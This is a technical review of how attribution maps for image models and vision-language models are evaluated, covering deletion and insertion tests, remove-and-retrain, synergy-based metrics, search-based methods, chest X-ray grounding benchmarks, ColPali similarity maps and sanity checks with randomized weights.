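Comparing an attribution map with regions marked by people can't show what caused a model's answer. *RISE* therefore introduced two tests, deletion and insertion, that alter the image and measure how the model's output changes.

Researchers still use these tests to validate new methods. For example, *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) builds an attention map for questions about charts and uses a deletion test to argue that the map is causally faithful.

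### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test removes parts of the image, starting with those that the map scores highest, and records the model's confidence in its original answer after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall early. The insertion test starts with the whole image hidden and restores the parts in the same order, so confidence should rise early. Each test's score is the area under its confidence curve, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

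As an example, take a photograph with four patches: a racket, a hand, a net and some sky. The model's confidence in "yes" is 0.9 with the whole photograph and 0.1 with everything hidden. One map ranks the patches in the order just given, and another ranks them in reverse. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Share of patches removed or restored | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Area |
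| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion, racket first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, racket last | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, racket first | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, racket last | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.275 |

The first map does better on both tests. Each map's deletion area equals the other's insertion area because deleting patches in one order produces the same images as inserting them in the opposite order, provided both tests hide patches in the same way. Researchers often subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.45 for the first map and −0.45 for the second. This difference averages exactly zero over random orders, so zero is a natural baseline.

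According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the deletion test favours sharp maps on real images, while the insertion test favours spread-out ones because they also restore useful secondary information early. The paper uses this to explain why RISE does especially well on insertion and the paper's own method on deletion.

For generated text, researchers usually keep the original response fixed and measure its probability as they change the image. But many tokens in a response hardly depend on the image. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that names Leonardo da Vinci as a picture's painter. Blurring the picture barely changed the probability of the later pieces of the name, because the model could predict them from the earlier ones. They therefore measured only the tokens whose probability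 fell most when they blurred the whole image.

### What to put in place of a removed patch

A long-standing objection to both these tests and occlusion is that masked images are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the mask itself may change the output. *RISE* notes that restoring an oval region on a plain background could lead a classifier to label the image a balloon.

Blurring avoids sharp edges, but it may leave too much information in the image. *RISE* used a blurred background for insertion and plain grey for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained. With different fills, the two tests no longer use the same intermediate images, and a random order no longer has to score zero on average.

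The choice of fill can change the score more than the choice of method. Xing and colleagues tested their own method on LLaVA-1.5 with questions from the MMVP benchmark. Its insertion score was 0.81 with a blurred background, 0.70 with random noise and 0.64 with a blank background. With the blurred background, the next best method scored less than 0.01 lower.

*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. However, the area under the deletion curve gives the late steps, when most of the image is gone, as much weight as the early ones. Gong and colleagues partly avoided this by reporting results only until 30 percent of the pixels had been changed.

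Inpainting fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. The result looks more natural, but the software may put back what the test removed. For example, if a racket is removed from a photo that still shows a tennis court and an arm in mid-swing, the software could easily paint in another racket.

The most thorough solution is to retrain the model on masked images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-scored pixels from every training and test image, trains a new classifier, and measures the drop in accuracy. The paper repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed. Doing the same for a VLM would take a huge amount of compute.

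Retraining also changes what the test measures. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR evaluates a series of new models instead of the one the map explains, so the result is more about which features are informative in the dataset. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new classifier can also use the shape of the removed region as a clue. For example, if a map always highlights the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the classifier can learn to associate with birds.

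Song, Cha and Seo (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the model. They blurred finished maps without using the model again, so the blurring couldn't add information about it. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score on ROAD, a variant with a different removal procedure, in 78 of 81.

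They trace this to the shape of the masks. They removed half the pixels at random from a collection of bird photographs, and a retrained classifier was still 71 percent accurate. When they instead removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was only 28 percent. Neither mask depended on the model, but the rectangle would score much better as an explanation under ROAR.

A faithful map can also score worse than a ranking that ignores the model. In a simplified version of an example from their proof, the label always equals feature A, but the model relies on feature B. A faithful map ranks B highest. Removing B leaves A in place, so the retrained model is perfectly accurate and the map gets a bad score. A rule that always ranks A highest gets a good score without using the model.

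### When the text is enough

None of these replies solves the problem of cross-modal redundancy. If the text alone is enough for full confidence, the model's confidence stays at 1 however much of the image is masked. The deletion and insertion curves are then both flat with an area of 1, so every map, whether perfect or random, gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score. The ROAR paper acknowledged a similar limit for completely redundant features, where accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

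When the question gives away the answer, every map gets the same score, so a perfect map ties with a useless one. Ky and colleagues describe this as penalising faithful methods, but the penalty appears when someone reads the score on its own, because a deletion area of 0.9 could come from either a bad map or such a question.

One remedy is to drop the questions that barely need the image. Xing and colleagues found that blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30 percent on a quarter of the MMVP questions. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, the drop was that small on only 3 percent of them. They kept the questions for which every model's answer clearly depended on the image, which were 34 to 47 percent of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Deletion and insertion are more informative on those questions, but the results don't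 show how faithful the maps are on the questions that were dropped.

Ky and colleagues argue that redundancy makes the standard tests unreliable even on benchmarks designed to limit language priors. They tested eight attribution methods and a random baseline on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and a small InternVL model, using questions from RePOPE, CV-Bench and MMStar. They ranked the methods once by masking image patches with the text intact, and once by masking words with the image intact. Both rankings scored each method by the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve.

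The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. The correlation was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar. With only nine entries to rank, even 0.50 could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The paper attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but there are simpler explanations. Ranking patches and ranking words are separate tasks, and a method designed for images, such as Grad-CAM, may do well on one and badly on the other. The image test also could not separate the methods on Qwen2.5-VL. In the paper's detailed results, every method scored within 0.01 of zero on all three datasets, so the order of the methods there is mostly noise.

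In the text test, a random order should average zero, but the random baseline scored −0.63 on LLaVA-1.5 with RePOPE. The questions in RePOPE have nearly the same wording, so the "random" order may have been similar each time and happened to put the important words last. Alternatively, the insertion and deletion halves of the test may have treated words differently. Either problem would distort the ranking of the other methods, because a score of zero would no longer mean "no better than chance".

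### Synergistic Faithfulness

To replace the standard tests, Ky and colleagues proposed a metric based on the Harsanyi dividend, the amount that image and text add together beyond their separate effects. Let Iₖ and Tₖ be the highest-scored share k of the patches and words, and let ∅ stand for a fully masked input. At each step, the metric computes one dividend for removing these features and one for restoring them:

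removal(k) = f(I without Iₖ, T without Tₖ) − f(I without Iₖ, T) − f(I, T without Tₖ) + f(I, T)

restoration(k) = f(Iₖ, Tₖ) − f(Iₖ, ∅) − f(∅, Tₖ) + f(∅, ∅)

Synergistic Faithfulness is the average of the areas under these two curves. Ky and colleagues replaced masked patches with heavily blurred ones and masked words with padding tokens, and used the probability of the model's own answer as f. The method runs the model about 60 times for each map.

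They checked this shortcut against an exact calculation of the Shapley interaction index on 200 examples. To make the exact calculation possible, they grouped the input into eight features, which have only 256 possible combinations. The top patches formed one feature, the top words formed another, and everything else was divided into six mixed groups. The shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the exact calculation and took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. The correlation is good evidence that the metric approximates the interaction between the highlighted patches and words, but it doesn't establish that a more faithful map should have a larger interaction.

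The full benchmark gave these average scores:

| Method | CV-Bench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
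| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

Ky and colleagues conclude that attention-based methods are the most faithful. They suggest that LLaVA-CAM and Token Activation Map, two methods designed for VLMs, behave more like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out. In one example, the question was how many scarves a picture contained, and both methods highlighted a bright red mat on the ground.

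The gaps are small. AttnLRP leads the random baseline by 0.029, while scores for a single method vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14. The benchmark covers thousands of questions, so the lead is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small for a user to conclude much about any one map. The model also affects scores more than the method does. On MMStar, random maps for InternVL scored 0.172, more than twice the best method's score on either of the other two models.

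Attention rollout's second place is also surprising, because the method produces the same map for the answers "yes" and "no". A method can evidently do well on this metric without explaining why the model chose one answer over the other.

A more basic problem appears when either modality is enough for the answer. Suppose that, of many patches and words, only one of each matters, and the model is fully confident if it has at least one of the two. The dividend for this pair is −1, as in the earlier toy model where either input suffices. A correct map ranks both first, so it scores −1 at every step of removal and restoration and −1 overall, the lowest possible score.

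A random order does better. By the time a share k of each input has gone, both features are missing with probability k², so the average dividend is −k² and the area is −1/3. A map that ranks the two features last does better still, with a score of 0. The table compares this with the other two toy models, and with a plain deletion test that removes patches and words together:

| Toy model | Synergistic Faithfulness: correct map | Random order | Features ranked last | Joint deletion area: correct map | Random order |
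| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Additive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either suffices | −1 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Synergistic Faithfulness works as intended only when the model needs both inputs. It doesn't distinguish between maps when the inputs' effects add, and it ranks worse maps above better ones when the inputs are redundant, which is the case that motivated it. The positive averages in the benchmark suggest that synergy outweighed redundancy on those datasets, but a method would still have lost points for correctly finding redundant evidence.

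Joint deletion gives the correct map the best score in all three toy models. But when the model needs both inputs, it may not detect that a map has chosen the wrong patches, because removing the right word is enough to make confidence collapse. Deleting patches alone would detect that mistake. Yuan and colleagues report one test that changes only image tokens and another that changes image and question tokens together. They blur the selected regions in the photograph and rerun the vision encoder at every step, so information from a removed patch can't remain in neighbouring tokens.

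### Searching for regions that pass the test

Some methods search directly for the regions that do best on deletion and insertion. Xing and colleagues adapted one of these, IGOS++, to VLMs. It uses gradients to adjust a mask until hiding the highlighted regions makes the answer as unlikely as possible and showing only those regions makes it as likely as possible. A penalty keeps the regions small and smooth. On the MMVP questions they selected, with LLaVA-1.5, IGOS++ had a deletion area of 0.37 and an insertion area of 0.81, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for Grad-CAM.

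EAGLE, from Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, needs no gradients. It divides the image into 64 regions and adds them to the explanation one at a time, always choosing the region that gives the highest value of

score(S) = p(answer with only S visible) + 1 − p(answer with S hidden)

where S is the set of regions chosen so far. Ordering all 64 regions means scoring 2,080 sets, each with two runs of the model. For captions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, this took about seven minutes per image, compared with one minute for IGOS++. EAGLE's insertion area was 0.70 and its deletion area 0.46, while IGOS++ had 0.56 and 0.51.

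These methods would be expected to score best, because they optimise almost the same quantities that the tests measure. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, the scores closely followed the objective. When EAGLE used only the first term of its objective, which resembles the insertion test, it had an insertion area of 0.70 but a deletion area of 0.53. With only the terms that resemble the deletion test, the deletion area improved to 0.46 and the insertion area fell to 0.62. With the full objective, EAGLE matched the better result on each test.

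*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of search a better starting point. Its method, TRACE, samples many small sets of regions, keeps those that give the answer the highest probability when shown alone, and samples more sets like them. By default, it therefore maximizes the insertion score of a single set. On one version of CLIP, starting from TRACE's result improved the insertion area from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion area from 0.046 to 0.072. Gu and colleagues treat insertion as the main measure for this task and call the result an improvement in faithfulness, but a reader who cared more about deletion would conclude that faithfulness had declined.

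If a search finds three regions that restore the probability of a caption, the high score accurately reflects how the model responds to the masked image, but it is less certain whether the model relied on those regions in the original photograph. A search that compares thousands of masked images and keeps the most effective ones will also find masks that work by accident, like the oval that resembles a balloon. Grad-CAM can't benefit from such accidents because it doesn't use masked images. A fairer comparison would search with one kind of fill and test with another, although some accidental effects might carry over.

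The same concern applies to experiments that "repair" wrong answers. For RePOPE questions that a model had answered wrongly, Gu and colleagues used TRACE to find a small set of image regions that made the right answer likely. Showing the model only those regions corrected 94 percent of the errors for Qwen2.5-VL and 96 percent for LLaVA-1.5. But the search was given the right answer and selected regions to produce it. When a model has wrongly said that an object is present, hiding most of the picture may be enough to change its answer to "no".

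An individual example can be more convincing when editing the image corrects the model's mistake. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly covered by a fork, but identified it once the head of the fork was removed. This suggests that overlap between similar objects caused the mistake, and someone could test this with new photographs.

Evaluation settings also strongly affect the results for these methods. When Xing and colleagues tested their adaptation of IGOS++ on LLaVA-1.5 with MMVP, it did much better than a random order. When Chen and colleagues tested it on the same model and benchmark, its insertion and deletion areas were both 0.77, about what a random order would give. Xing and colleagues had dropped questions that barely needed the image, removed the multiple-choice options, measured only selected tokens, and rescaled the scores. Chen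 and colleagues also tried measuring only tokens that depended on the image, but the two areas were still almost equal, at 0.58, so the choice of tokens can't explain the whole difference.

The search results also cast doubt on redundancy as the reason for Ky and colleagues' flat scores on Qwen2.5-VL. Gu and colleagues ran a greedy search with the same 3-billion-parameter model on questions from POPE, the benchmark that RePOPE relabels, and reached an insertion area of 0.93 and a deletion area of 0.37. If the text alone had been enough for these answers, no order of removal could have lowered the deletion area that far. Some of the effect may come from accidental features of the masks, but the model's answers clearly could change with the image, so the eight methods may have failed to find the regions that mattered. LLaVA-CAM did no better than a random order in either study.

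### Rankings that change with the model

A method that does well on one model may do badly on another. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on three image models: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a transformer) and CLIP. They used ordinary photographs and ten collections of medical images, and ranked the methods by their average position on six measures, including deletion, insertion and how much slight noise in the image changes the map.

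SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked first on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base, ahead of only a deliberately random version of integrated gradients. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base but fourth on ResNet-50, and occlusion ranked first on CLIP. ViT-Base and this version of CLIP have the same basic architecture, so how a model was trained seems to affect the ranking too.

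The overall rankings combine several qualities, including stability under noise, which is different from faithfulness. The measures of faithfulness also disagreed. On ordinary photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM had a high insertion area of 0.53, but its deletion area was 0.14, twice that of a variant of integrated gradients. This fits the idea that insertion favours spread-out maps. Occlusion may have done well on CLIP partly because it builds its map much the way the deletion test scores one, by covering regions and measuring the change in output.

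Kowsar and colleagues discarded CLIP's text encoder and treated the rest as an ordinary image classifier, so their results don't cover explanations that involve words. They also tested only correctly classified images. But results for generative VLMs also depend on the model. When Chen and colleagues explained individual object names in captions, Token Activation Map had an insertion area of 0.58 and a deletion area of 0.32 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA-1.5 the figures were 0.39 and 0.42, slightly worse than a random order should do. In Ky and colleagues' image test, Token Activation Map also scored below random on LLaVA-1.5 for RePOPE and MMStar.

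Scores also depend on the word being explained. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, Token Activation Map's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.23 for object names in captions. The difference on the same model was almost zero in Ky and colleagues' benchmark, where the target was usually "Yes", "No" or an option letter.

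## Tests in which the right answer is known

Deletion and insertion scores are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score a perfect map would get. Some researchers therefore look for cases where they can establish what the model relied on, and check whether an attribution map highlights it.

### Selecting X-rays by editing them

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built MedGround-Bench, a set of questions about chest X-rays. They started from three collections in which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings. Each finding became a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows evidence of an enlarged heart. Since the box only shows where the finding is, they put each model through three steps on each question:

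1. Ask about the original X-ray. Keep the question only if the model answers correctly.
2. Use RadEdit, an image editor for X-rays, to repaint the inside of the box without the finding. Keep the question only if the answer changes.
3. Repaint everything outside the box instead, once without the finding and once without any abnormality. Keep the question only if the answer stays the same both times.

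The second step shows that the answer depends on what is in the box. The third removes cases where almost any edit would have changed the model's answer.

Xiong and colleagues did this for six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which either answered directly or reasoned first. They kept 3,940 question-model pairs, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. Each model started with 6,170 questions, so only 5 to 6 percent of the pairs in each mode were kept.

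Every question is about a finding that is present, so the right answer is always "yes". Without reasoning, Gemma3-4B answered 85 percent of the questions from the ImaGenome collection correctly, but only 3 percent passed all three steps. A model that said "yes" to everything would always pass the first step and never the second. It would therefore have been a mistake to skip the filter and compare maps with the experts' boxes on all the correct answers.

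However, the questions that pass the filter are unusual. RadEdit repaints all the boxes for a finding at once, but if something outside them is enough for the model to keep answering "yes", the filter drops the question. The filter also seems to favour large regions. A large box gives the editor more to change in the second step and less in the third, which may be why the share of ImaGenome questions with more than two marked regions of anatomy rose from 28 to 45 percent after filtering.

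### How eleven methods scored

Xiong and colleagues turned each heat map into boxes so that they could compare it with the experts' boxes. They kept roughly the highest-scored tenth of the pixels and drew a box around each connected group. They then computed three measures:

- **Overlap:** the area that the two sets of boxes share, divided by the area that either covers.
- **Precision:** the share of the map's boxes that lies inside the experts' boxes.
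- **Recall:** the share of the experts' boxes that the map's boxes cover.

For example, if the experts' box covers 40 squares, the map's box covers 50, and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60, or 50 percent. Precision is 60 percent and recall is 75 percent.

The table gives the results for direct answers, in percent. MedFocus is Xiong and colleagues' own method, and MedSAM is a program that outlines structures in medical images.

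| Method | Overlap, ImaGenome | Overlap, VinDR-CXR | Overlap, PadChest-GR | Precision, ImaGenome | Recall, ImaGenome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| Relevance propagation | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 22.6 | 6.8 |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 46.4 | 13.5 |
| Attention of one head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 | 48.2 | 19.1 |
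| RISE | 19.2 | 10.1 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 24.2 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 | 60.3 | 36.7 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.5 | 7.4 | 18.3 | 44.4 | 65.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 | 44.8 | 80.6 |
| Asking the model for a description, then MedSAM | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 | 46.6 | 74.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 99.9 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 64.7 | 80.1 |

Gradient-weighted attention looks like the best of the 11 existing methods on ImaGenome, but its recall is almost 100 percent and its overlap almost equals its precision. A box around the whole image would produce the same pattern. The conversion to boxes may partly explain this, since a thin bright frame around the edge of an X-ray, for instance, would become one box that covers the whole image.

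If gradient-weighted attention did box nearly the whole image, its scores are roughly what a method can get without finding anything. No existing method beat it on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Five beat it on VinDR-CXR, where the experts' boxes are much smaller, and occlusion scored well above the others.

By the same reasoning, attention rollout's brightest areas seem to fall outside the experts' boxes more often than chance would predict. The experts' boxes would cover about 39 percent of the average ImaGenome X-ray, so a small box placed at random would have a precision of about 39 percent. Rollout's precision was 12.7 percent. But rollout came second in Ky and colleagues' benchmark, which used a different measure and different images.

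Overlap with the experts' boxes can be misleading on its own, as the results for occlusion illustrate. About 60 percent of the area that occlusion highlighted was inside the boxes, but it covered only 37 percent of the boxed area. The map may be at fault, or the model may have used only part of a large box. If repainting a whole lung changes the answer, the model may still have used only part of that lung. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also use evidence outside the box, but for these scores it matters more that the model may use only some of what is inside.

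The fixed cut-off also lowered some methods' scores. When Xiong and colleagues chose the best cut-off for each method and model on 144 separate PadChest-GR questions, average overlap across the three collections rose from 14.0 to 25.3 percent for the attention of one head, from 13.2 to 26.4 percent for integrated gradients and from 20.4 to 25.8 percent for occlusion. But gradient-weighted attention averages about 26 percent if each sample counts equally, so tuning only brought these three methods up to about the level of boxing the whole image. MedFocus, which needs no cut-off, scored 37.9 percent.

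A single cut-off for each method and model also can't suit both a collection with large boxes and one with small boxes. The results show that these maps, converted this way, are poor at outlining the region that mattered, but are weaker evidence about whether the maps rank individual patches correctly.

### How MedFocus finds a region

MedFocus uses a fixed list of 11 parts of the chest, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. To find them in a new X-ray, it starts from a normal X-ray in which their positions are known. It treats brightness as a quantity of material and calculates how to match the normal X-ray to the new one with the least movement of material. Disease can add or remove bright tissue, so the calculation allows the two X-rays to differ in total brightness. MedSAM then refines the outline of each part.

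Next, MedFocus covers each part with a black box and measures how much less likely the model's original response becomes. It also covers four left-right pairs, such as both lungs together. For a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

effect of region c = Σₜ max(0, log p(yₜ | original image) − log p(yₜ | image with c covered))

where each probability also takes into account the question and the earlier tokens of the response. MedFocus reports the region with the largest effect. For the one-word answer "yes", a drop in probability from 0.9 to 0.3 gives an effect of log 3, or about 1.1. If covering a region never brings the probability below 75 percent of its original value, MedFocus highlights the entire image.

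MedFocus gives a causal explanation and took 1.65 seconds per sample, compared with 0.53 for Grad-CAM and 2.64 for occlusion. When the models reasoned before answering, MedFocus's overlap on ImaGenome was still 53.0 percent, while Grad-CAM++'s fell from 30.5 to 23.7 percent.

Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus fell back on the entire image much less often when models reasoned, and they suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently. A simpler explanation is that the formula adds up drops over every token and ignores increases, so a long response can pass the threshold even if no single word depends much on the region. If covering a region makes each of 100 tokens 1 percent less likely, the total effect is about 1.0, and the ratio that MedFocus compares with its 75 percent threshold is 37 percent.

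### Does MedFocus have an unfair advantage?

MedFocus gets its list of regions from ImaGenome, whose boxes mark those same regions. On ImaGenome, it therefore chooses from a short list of regions that make up the right answers, while the other methods have to find the region pixel by pixel. The marked region included a lung in 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples with direct answers, so a method that ignored the model and always boxed both lungs might score well and would be a useful baseline.

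On VinDR-CXR, MedFocus scored only slightly higher than occlusion (14.9 versus 13.6 percent), and occlusion had higher precision (22.1 versus 16.0 percent). Small findings are difficult for MedFocus because the smallest area it can highlight is a whole part of the chest. In an example with a nodule, a small spot in the lung, it highlighted most of the lung area for every model. For a seventh model, Lingshu-7B, MedFocus had a larger lead over occlusion on VinDR-CXR (26.7 versus 20.1 percent), but only 41 VinDR-CXR samples passed the filter.

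MedFocus's average overlap on ImaGenome also depends on how many samples each model supplied. MedFocus did best on the two versions of MedGemma, a medical model, which supplied 505 of the 804 samples. If all six models had counted equally, the average overlap would have been 49.9 percent instead of 54.3 percent.

A more general concern is that MedFocus resembles the filter that selected the samples. The filter keeps questions for which changing a large region changes the answer, and MedFocus searches for a large region whose removal makes the answer less likely. Occlusion and RISE covered squares of 8 by 8 pixels, and a model can probably recognise most findings with one such square missing. RISE covered half the squares at a time, but it used only 64 random masks for 784 squares, so its maps must have been noisy.

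MedFocus resembles the filter but removes regions differently. When Xiong and colleagues had MedFocus repaint regions with RadEdit, as the filter does, its average overlap fell from 37.9 to 32.3 percent. If MedFocus did well mainly because it resembles the filter, using the same editor should have helped.

They also compared the region that MedFocus chose with a region of the same size on the opposite side of the image. The original answer had an average probability of 0.22 when a black box covered the chosen region and 0.57 when it covered the other, so the size of the box doesn't explain the whole effect. But MedFocus had picked its region because covering it had the largest effect, so a difference in this direction was almost inevitable.

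A fairer comparison would give every method the same 11 regions. For example, one could average Grad-CAM's scores within each region and report the region with the highest average. If Grad-CAM then came close to MedFocus, the list of regions would explain most of the original gap. Otherwise, MedFocus's advantage would come from covering regions and measuring the effect.

### Planting a word on a page

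Another way to know the right answer is to build the image. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, did this for the similarity maps of ColPali, a VLM that searches documents by treating each page as an image. ColPali produces a vector for every patch of the page and every token of the search query, then computes

score(query, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

where qᵢ is the vector of query token i and dⱼ is the vector of patch j. Each token thus counts only the patch that matches it best. A similarity map for a word colours every patch by its match with that word.

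Zimmermann and Boussard object that similarity has no direct link to the model's decision. This is a fair objection to similarity maps for CLIP, whose score doesn't use the patch vectors from the last layer. It is too strong for ColPali, where a word's contribution to the score is its similarity to the brightest patch. They also object, more convincingly, that a patch's vector contains information from the whole page, so a map may correctly show which vector mattered but be wrong about where its information came from.

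They made four kinds of page, each with one special patch:

- a black patch on a white page
- a patch with a word in it on an otherwise blank page
- a patch with a word in it, with a different word in all the other patches
- a patch with a word in it, surrounded by filler text

In one test, researchers moved a special patch across the page and recorded whether it was the brightest on the map. On white pages, the black patch was never the brightest on ColPali's map, although it usually ranked near the top. ColQwen, a similar search model, ranged from always right to never right depending on the patch's position.

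All the models tested, including a general-purpose Gemma 3, became more accurate as the pages looked more like real documents. Tests with the black patch may therefore be a poor guide to how the maps behave on ordinary pages, for the same reason that tests with masked photographs are a poor guide to ordinary photographs.

Related words did not consistently make the maps worse. Zimmermann and Boussard compared 10 pairs of words with similar meanings and 10 unrelated pairs, with one word in the special patch and the other everywhere else. On a scale from 0 for the top rank to 1 for the bottom, related words moved the right patch down the ranking by 0.03 for ColPali and 0.09 for ColQwen, but up by 0.14 for Gemma 3.

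This test is less conclusive than MedGround-Bench because the page's score may not depend on the vector of the patch where the word appears. *ColPali* (2024), which introduced the model, had already noted that some blank patches get high similarity, and suggested that the model reuses them to store information about the whole page. If so, a bright blank patch correctly shows which vector the model used, but will mislead a reader who takes it as the word's location. *NeoMME* (2026), which introduces a newer search model, gives a similar warning about its own maps and treats them only as a rough diagnostic.

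### Heat maps for things that aren't there

When a photograph shows a dog and no cat, a map for "cat" often highlights the dog, although the obvious right answer might seem to be to highlight nothing. Bilgiç and colleagues, who explained why this happens, also measured how often it does. They used 4,276 photographs with exact outlines of the objects. For each photograph, they made one map for an object that was present and one for an object that was absent, then compared both maps with the outline of the present object.

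They repeated this after correcting the text vector. For each target word, a language model listed 40 related concepts: 15 that look similar, 15 that often appear in the same scenes, and 10 broader or narrower terms. The correction repeatedly picks the concept most similar to what is left of the target's vector and removes the part they share. If "cat" and "dog" have a similarity of 0.6, removing "dog" from "cat" leaves a vector of length 0.8, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The correction then rescales this vector to length one.

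The table shows the average overlap with the outline for CLIP, in percent. LeGrad and AttentionCAM are two more methods that use the gradients of attention weights.

| Method | Present object | Absent object | Present, corrected | Absent, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 40.9 | 61.3 | 40.7 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 48.7 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 43.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.7 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 34.2 |
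| AttentionCAM | 40.1 | 33.3 | 48.0 | 36.6 |

Before the correction, gradient-weighted attention matched the outline of the object in the image almost as well when the text named something absent. The correction widened the gap, mostly by improving the maps for present objects. Across nine combinations of method and model, the average match rose from 48.2 to 51.6 percent for present objects and from 40.1 to 40.3 percent for absent ones. The proof that the correction removes the shared signal assumes that a map depends linearly on the text vector. These results suggest that other things also cause maps to highlight regions for absent objects.

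In a study with 200 people, the corrected maps also made it easier to tell which class a map was for. This makes them more useful to readers but isn't evidence that they are faithful.

Also, a blank map may not always be the right answer, because the dog could really have raised CLIP's score for "cat". Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that CLIP itself often wrongly predicts that a concept is present. One could tell a bad map from a mistaken model by covering the dog and checking whether the score for "cat" falls.

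Closely related concepts can also share a location. *TextCAM* (2025) describes two classifiers that use the same image features, one trained to recognise an object's shape and the other its colour. Their Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, because both highlighted the object. Neither map is wrong, since the shape and colour of a red ball occupy the same pixels, but the maps can't show whether a model relied on "red" or "ball".

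### Maps from a model with random weights

For most images, nobody knows what a correct attribution map would look like. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that we can still know when a map should change. Replacing a model's learned weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so a method that produces the same map before and after can't be showing what the model learned.

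"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested attribution methods on image classifiers in two ways. The first check replaced the model's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. The second trained a model on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained model.

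Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. It had helped people in Selvaraju and colleagues' trials, so a map can help people tell two classes apart even if most of its detail comes from the image alone. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

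Maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed the outline of a bird after several layers were randomized, because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels always score zero, so a white digit on a black background shows up as a digit whatever the weights are. The signs of the scores did change, and the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The methods were responding to the weights, but someone looking only at the brightness of each pixel in the maps could have missed it.

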